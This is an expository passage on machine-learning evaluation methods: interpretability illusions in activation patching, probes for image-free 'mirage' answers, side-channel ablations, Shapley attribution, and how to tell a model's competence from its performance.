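They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the sentences about Mary and John. A direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode which name came first, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching that direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer raised it by 8%.

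Researchers can change a fact in a language model by altering the weights of one layer. Hase and colleagues found that this works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Work by Makelov and colleagues may explain why. They showed that such an edit is nearly equivalent to patching one direction, so it too can work by opening an unused path.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad because it includes explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues had not rejected the method altogether, and had also reported a direction elsewhere in GPT-2 Small that held up under several further experiments.

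Comparing a patch along one direction with a patch of the whole component is a sensible first check, but it isn't conclusive, because in *Whose Effect Is It?* the direction that held up also had a larger effect than the whole-component patch. Checking whether the patched activations are unusually large doesn't help either. The change along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the runs (2.8 against 4 in the example), so the patched activations can be normal in size and still be a combination that the network never produces. The risk comes from choosing a direction *because* its patch has a large effect. A tester who finds the direction another way, or checks it on a different task, has better evidence.

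### Two ways to answer without looking

Vision-language models can describe an image even when there is none. *Mirage Probes* trains probes to tell whether a model's reply about a real image came from the image or is this same kind of description, called a mirage.

To get examples of "mirage-like" and "non-mirage" replies, the researchers first asked the model every question with and without its image. They labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like" if the reply without it gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage" if the reply without it said that the model couldn't see an image. They dropped the unclear cases. The labels are guesses, because a model that uses an image may still give the answer it would have guessed without it.

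A probe trained on these labels might learn only which topics produce mirages. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. Sometimes one wording led to a mirage-like reply and another didn't, giving them a pair with the same image and nearly the same question.

They also trained a text-only control, a simple classifier that saw which words and word pairs appeared in the reply but none of the activations. The table compares this control with a linear probe on the residual stream, the running total passed between layers. Both were trained on the pairs, and guessing would score 50%.

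| Model | Benchmark | Linear probe | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| | MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% |
| | MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL | VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| | MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The probe beat the text classifier in every row, but by only 3.0 points in one row and 1.3 in another, which had 18 training examples. The evidence is reasonable for VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, and thin for MMMU-Pro. A better text classifier might close some of the gaps, so the paper's claim that the control rules out cues in the wording is too strong.

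The text-only classifier was most useful as a control when the researchers trained on all their examples instead of matched pairs. It scored between 67.5% and 81.5% on the individual benchmarks and beat the linear probe every time. Without the pairs, the probe's accuracy would not have been evidence of anything beyond what was already detectable in the text of the replies.

Another probe reached 97.4% on VQA-RAD using the difference between the activations with and without the image. That figure is hard to interpret because the labels came from comparing the model's replies under the same two conditions, so the difference partly contains the labeling rule. If the model replies that it can't see an image when none is given, its activations will differ greatly from those behind a normal answer. The text-only control wasn't given that reply, so it can't test for this.

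The researchers suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in language, as when the wording of an exam question makes one diagnosis likely. In the other, it forms a false internal image and answers as though it were looking at a real one. If they are right, rewriting leaky questions would reduce only the first kind.

Their evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain few clues to the answer. They measured how much the question text raises the model's probability for the right answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the text raised that probability on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA and slightly lowered it on VQA-RAD. If the model can't get its VQA-RAD answers from language habits, it may be getting them from a false image.

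There are simpler explanations. The other two benchmarks are multiple-choice, so their text lists the right answer among the options, which alone could raise that answer's probability. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like replies required the image, compared with 99% of those with non-mirage replies. Separating two mechanisms should have made each easier to detect, but when the researchers trained separate probes on questions that did and didn't seem to require the image, accuracy stayed at about 60%.

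The researchers present the two kinds as a hypothesis, and Ahmed's team notes that they tested no intervention. Ahmed's team gives a related account, in which a model given no image answers as if it had filled in the most likely image for the question.

A tester could test the hypothesis by erasing the direction that the VQA-RAD probe found and checking whether the model says more often that the image is missing, with erasing a random direction as the control. If there are two mechanisms, erasing the probe's direction should change replies on VQA-RAD much more than on questions whose text gives the answer away.

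### When to look inside

Withholding the picture takes less work than probing the network or switching off parts of it, and it is enough to show how much of a score a model can get without the picture. An external test like this also measures the behaviour people care about, whereas a probe may measure something that has no effect on behaviour.

Internal tests are worth the effort when the tester can't remove the information from the input. No filter removed race from Gichoya's X-rays and left them usable. A hospital with access to its pneumonia network could erase race from the activations and see whether the diagnoses change, or whether the error rates for different groups become more similar. Memorised answers and awareness of a test are similar cases, because they arise in the model and may leave no trace in the prompt. Developers who want to repair a network also need to know which part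 to change, and they can't learn that from a falling score.

These methods require the network's weights, which companies rarely share, and labelled examples of the property being tested. Erasing one property from every layer took up to 500 gigabytes of storage in the *LEACE* experiments. Each result also needs its own control, such as random labels for a probe, random directions for an erasure, or a second replacement value for an ablation.

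An internal finding is most convincing when it predicts something an outsider can check. Janizek's team found from a model's activations that words associated with purple ink pushed it towards "malignant". They then drew ink dots on pictures of plain skin and saw the diagnosis shift. Someone who doubted their reading of the activations could repeat the second experiment using only the pictures and the model's answers.

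## What a drop, or no drop, does and does not show

When a tester closes a side channel, the score can stay the same, fall partway or fall to chance. Each result supports only a limited conclusion and has a rival explanation that the tester should check first.

| Channel closed | Score | What follows | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side channel | Holds | The system can get this score without that channel | Another side channel carries the same answer |
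| Side channel | Falls in part | Some right answers depended on the channel | The change made the items harder or stranger |
| Side channel | Falls to chance | The channels still open did not give this system the answer | The change disabled the system, or, in a cleaned benchmark, the selection favoured items it gets wrong |
| Intended channel | Holds | Other information is enough for this score | Some of the intended information survived the removal |
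| Intended channel | Falls in part | Other information is enough for part of the score | The remaining information is knowledge that the claim should permit |
| Intended channel | Falls to chance | This system can't get the answer from the remaining input | The system stopped answering normally, or it uses a shortcut that needs both channels, like the code words of Feng and colleagues |

A drop on one test and no drop on another are more informative together than either is alone. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions about pictures, 79% when the tester makes all the options equally long, and 26% without the pictures. The 79% shows that the model hardly needs the length cue, and the 26% shows that it needs the pictures.

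Different changes can produce the same partial drop in an average score. If a score drops from 80% to 60%, the model may now fail a quarter of the items it used to get right and still get the rest, or it may have become somewhat less reliable on every item. Running each item several times can distinguish the two.

### When either channel is enough

Suppose a system answers four-option questions about pictures, and the wording of the options also gives the answers away. The system scores 90% with the picture, the wording cue, or both, and 25% with neither. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 90%. A tester who removes one at a time and treats the drop in score as a measure of importance will conclude that neither matters, although removing both lowers the score by 65 points.

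Testing every combination of open and closed channels reveals the dependence. The table compares this system with two others that match its scores when both channels are open and when both are closed.

| | Either is enough | Each adds half | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither open | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Picture only | 90% | 57.5% | 25% |
| Wording only | 90% | 57.5% | 25% |
| Both open | 90% | 90% | 90% |
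| Drop when the picture alone is closed | 0 | 32.5 | 65 |

Each channel can be open or closed, so every additional channel doubles the number of conditions. The nine channels listed for the pneumonia network would make 512 conditions, or about 235,000 predictions on a test of 460 X-rays. That is feasible for an image classifier but not for an agent that spends an hour on each task. A smaller plan is to close all the suspected side channels at once, then each one alone and each pair. The single closures, the pairs and the intact test make 46 conditions. Those 46 conditions would still miss three channels that each suffice on their own, unless the tester also closed all three together.

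The *Shapley value* condenses such a table into one number per channel. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a game fairly among players who had cooperated. To apply it here, the tester starts with every channel closed, opens them one at a time, and notes how much each adds. What a channel adds depends on what is already open, so the tester averages over every possible order. With two channels, the picture's share is

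½ × (picture only − neither) + ½ × (both − wording only)

= ½ × (90 − 25) + ½ × (90 − 90) = 32.5 points

The wording cue also gets 32.5 points, and the two shares add up to the full 65. *SHAPE* (2022), which applies the method to the types of input a model receives, lists this as one of four properties of a fair division. The other three are that interchangeable channels get equal shares, that a channel which never changes the score gets nothing, and that shares from two tests can be added together. Only the Shapley value gives a division with all four. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) uses the same method inside networks, removing units in many combinations. Removing them one at a time can mislead there too, since later layers may make up for the loss of an earlier one.

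Shapley values correct the error of giving both channels zero, but they don't reveal redundancy. The picture's share is 32.5 points in all three columns of the table, although the systems would behave very differently without the picture. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a similar point for two models that always give identical answers. Each gets half the credit, even though removing either one would lose nothing.

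Partial overlap can be hard to notice in real results. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of three agents in which agent A received 3 points of credit, B received 11 and C none. When credit was measured by removing one agent at a time, A received none and B only 8. The paper presents this as a failure that occurs even without redundancy. But if C added nothing and an empty team scores zero, then B alone would have scored all 14 points and A alone 6, so A's work was redundant. The scores for each combination of agents would have made this obvious, so they are worth publishing alongside any shares of credit.

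A single cell in the table is often the most useful for judging competence. The system in the first column scores 90% with the picture and no wording cue, so it can answer from the picture. A conflict test is the way to find out whether it still does so when the cue is also there.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Reports of shortcuts often run together three claims:

- A shortcut can solve the benchmark.
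- This model uses the shortcut.
- This model lacks the competence.

A benchmark can contain a shortcut that a model doesn't use for most of its answers. In SNLI, the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label, but Srikanth and Rudinger found that RoBERTa usually answered according to the premise when it was rewritten. They compare this to a person who learns from examples that make cheating possible. That person would have to cheat if given only part of the input, but might still learn to do the task properly when given all of it. They therefore call partial-input results "agnostic warning signs".

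A model can have the competence and still use a shortcut. Phi-2 had probably memorised some of the old arithmetic problems, but it could also solve many new ones.

A model can lack the competence without using any shortcut. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe a program that picks every word at random. It will occasionally get an answer right, but it can't do the task, and its failures don't show whether the benchmark has a shortcut.

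Training a blind model can show only that a shortcut exists. Showing that the model in question uses the shortcut requires changing the cue for that model. To show that the model lacks the competence, the tester needs to find that it fails on items where the shortcut is unavailable and the model has all the information it should need. Even then, something other than missing ability could explain the failure.

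### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's *competence*, what they know about a language, from *performance*, what they do with it on a particular occasion. People who know English well sometimes say "I swimmed", and they get lost in sentences with too many nested clauses because their memory is limited.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish performance from competence in machines, as psychologists do in infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when psychologists put on a puppet show for them, they stared longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. Dropping toys may therefore show only that babies have poor control of their hands.

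A machine may fail a test because of the list of answers it is allowed to give. Some image classifiers label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But some of these strange answers came from a test that did not offer "none of these" as an option. When Zhou and Firestone showed people the same patterns and made them choose from a classifier's labels, people agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict.

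Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call such an obstacle an *auxiliary* demand if it lowers the score and isn't part of the competence. For example, a tester can ask a language model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or compare the probabilities the model gives to the two. Hu and Frank found that models often do better on grammar when tested by their probabilities than by their answers. Answering requires an explicit judgement about grammar, which many fluent speakers also find difficult. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model that can't answer in the format a test requires may still give the right completion a higher probability.

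Unequal help can have the same effect as an added demand. In one comparison, people did better than language models on grammar in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Whether a demand is auxiliary depends on the claim being tested. Language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. They compare this to a limit on perception and conclude that the failure reveals little about the model's cognitive abilities. That is right if the claim is that the model can count, but the failure is evidence against a claim that it can check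 a document's spelling, because that task requires reading letters.

### When an excuse is justified

An inventive defender can blame failure on any test on some added demand. Defenders of facilitated communication, for example, attributed its failures to anxiety. Some researchers reject this excuse for language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes Katzir's claim that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault", but argues that a model's probabilities can contain knowledge that its answers to a prompt don't express.

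*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) defends a view like Katzir's with a testable reason. Limited time and memory explain why people struggle with nested sentences, but according to the paper, there is no reason to think that more of either would change how a language model handles them. On other tasks, more time does help models that reason before answering. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experiment in which allowing more reasoning raised scores on difficult mathematics and science questions. Limited resources can therefore explain a model's errors too, but each such explanation needs evidence, and the same standard should apply to people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against dismissing human errors as slips while counting every model error as a lack of competence.

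A dispute about letter-string analogies provides an example of such evidence. In one of these problems, "abcd" changes to "abce", and the solver has to change "ijkl" in the same way, to "ijkm". GPT-3 did well on these problems. To find out whether it was relying on familiar sequences, critics shuffled the alphabet, which made the sequences new but kept the reasoning the same. One shuffled alphabet begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, j, r, q, so if "xylk" changes to "xylw", "tnjr" should change to "tnjq".

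Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that people still did well on simple problems of this kind, while the scores of three GPT models fell sharply. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions in a list, which language models did badly. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used only to look up the letters' positions, and its score rose to about the human level.

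This is good evidence that GPT-4 could handle the analogy once it had the positions. But the researchers had told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it worked without code, whereas with code it usually reasoned step by step, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. Letting GPT-4 reason without code would have separated the effect of reasoning from the effect of code.

Lewis and Mitchell tested the added demand by itself. They gave the models a shuffled alphabet and asked which letter came just before or after a given one. The models were usually right, so they understood the new order, but they still failed many of the analogies. This makes it less likely that the added demand caused the failures, but doesn't rule it out, because finding one neighbour is easier than finding several while also working out a rule. Lewis and Mitchell did not allow step-by-step reasoning or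 test models trained for it, so their result applies to models that answer immediately.

Another of their results is harder to explain by difficulty with counting. In a digit-grid puzzle, the missing entry had always been at the bottom right. When they moved the gap elsewhere, people did as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse. The puzzle didn't use a shuffled alphabet, so that can't be the cause. A defender of the models could propose that this puzzle adds some other demand, but if every failure needs a new explanation, a weakness in the reasoning itself soon becomes more plausible. Grzankowski and colleagues treat this as a comparison of explanations, in which a failure is evidence against a competence unless some explanation that preserves the competence is at least as good.

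An excuse deserves weight if it passes most of these checks:

- The system also fails when the tester presents the added demand alone.
- Its score recovers when it gets help with that demand and with nothing else.
- It succeeds on other tests of the same competence that lack the demand.
- The defender predicted these results before seeing them.

If the failure persists after every reasonable accommodation, it is much stronger evidence that the ability is missing. Firestone gives the example of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught Nim sign language and had a human family raise him. He learned some signs but never the grammar.

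Firestone cites an experiment in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge simple drawings. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million examples, whereas people needed six. The networks had only two labels to choose from, as people did, and poor visual acuity did not cause their failure. The conclusion applies to those networks, which were built before 2018, and not to machine vision in general.

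### What "real" could mean

People disagree about whether to call a system's competence real once the system passes every test in a stated range and no tester can find a shortcut.

Harding and Sharadin give a mainly behavioural account of when a model can do a task. They say it can if there are conditions, such as a suitable prompt, in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. They use "attempt" loosely. Their test for one is that the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't.

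A model told to always output 57 will answer "What is 23 + 34?" correctly. If the tester changes 23 to 24, the correct answer becomes 58, but this model will still output 57. A model that adds the numbers will output 58, and will output 57 again if the tester only rewords the original question as "the sum of 23 and 34".

The condition about attempts keeps refusals from counting as inability. Safety training may teach a model to refuse requests it can still carry out, and a different prompt may reveal that ability. But the condition also lets a tester discard failures by not counting them as attempts. If 95 of 100 outputs don't count as attempts and the other five are right, the evidence for the ability is weak, as Harding and Sharadin acknowledge.

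The best argument for the behavioural answer is that people rely on a competence to handle new cases. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries by their condition, because the forgeries he has seen happen to be in worse shape. He lacks the ability, since a well-preserved forgery would fool him. But if his rule gave the right answer for every possible vase, they think it would be fair to say that he can detect forgeries. Also requiring a particular inner process could exclude a system merely because it works in an unfamiliar way. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for dismissing a general method because humans don't use it.

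The mechanistic answer starts from the fact that very different systems can produce the same outputs, so Da Pelo and colleagues treat successful output as only part of the evidence for a competence. A table listing the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers would pass any test of two-digit addition, and so would a program that carries digits. Only the program could also add three-digit numbers, and a tester could predict this from how it works, without trying any. When a competence covers too many cases to test, the mechanism may be the best guide to the untested ones.

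Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify which problems the claim covers. Both sides can accept that the table is reliable for two-digit sums and useless for addition in general. The mechanism then matters mainly as evidence about cases outside the test. Finding a good mechanism can't replace testing, because the mechanism may be present without controlling the answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe networks trained on 12-hour clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 is 2. After a network had developed a general method, answers it had memorised earlier could still interfere and lower its score on new problems.

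Some of the disagreement remains. Harding and Sharadin accept that no behavioural test can separate two abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions. Their example is real understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together. If those two never differed in behaviour, closing side channels could not distinguish them either.

Most practical claims of competence require more than right answers but less than a human expert's method. A hospital that wants a network to detect pneumonia "from the appearance of the lungs" has specified the information the network should use, but not that it should follow a radiologist's steps. Closing side channels suits this kind of claim because it tests which information the answers depend on, without testing how the network processes it.

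### Judging a published test

- **The claim.** Do the researchers state the ability, the range of cases and the information the system may use?
- **The scores.** Do they report the full score, the blind score and the chance level for the same items?
- **The control.** Did they make an equally large change where it should not matter?
- **Combinations.** Did they close the suspected channels together as well as separately?
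- **The items.** Did the tested model's own answers help decide which items stayed in the test?
- **Sensitivity.** If the score held, were there enough items to detect a drop that would matter?
- **Added demands.** If the score fell, did they check whether the system could meet the test's other demands?
- **The conclusion.** Is it about the benchmark, this model's use of a shortcut or this model's ability, and did the experiment test that?
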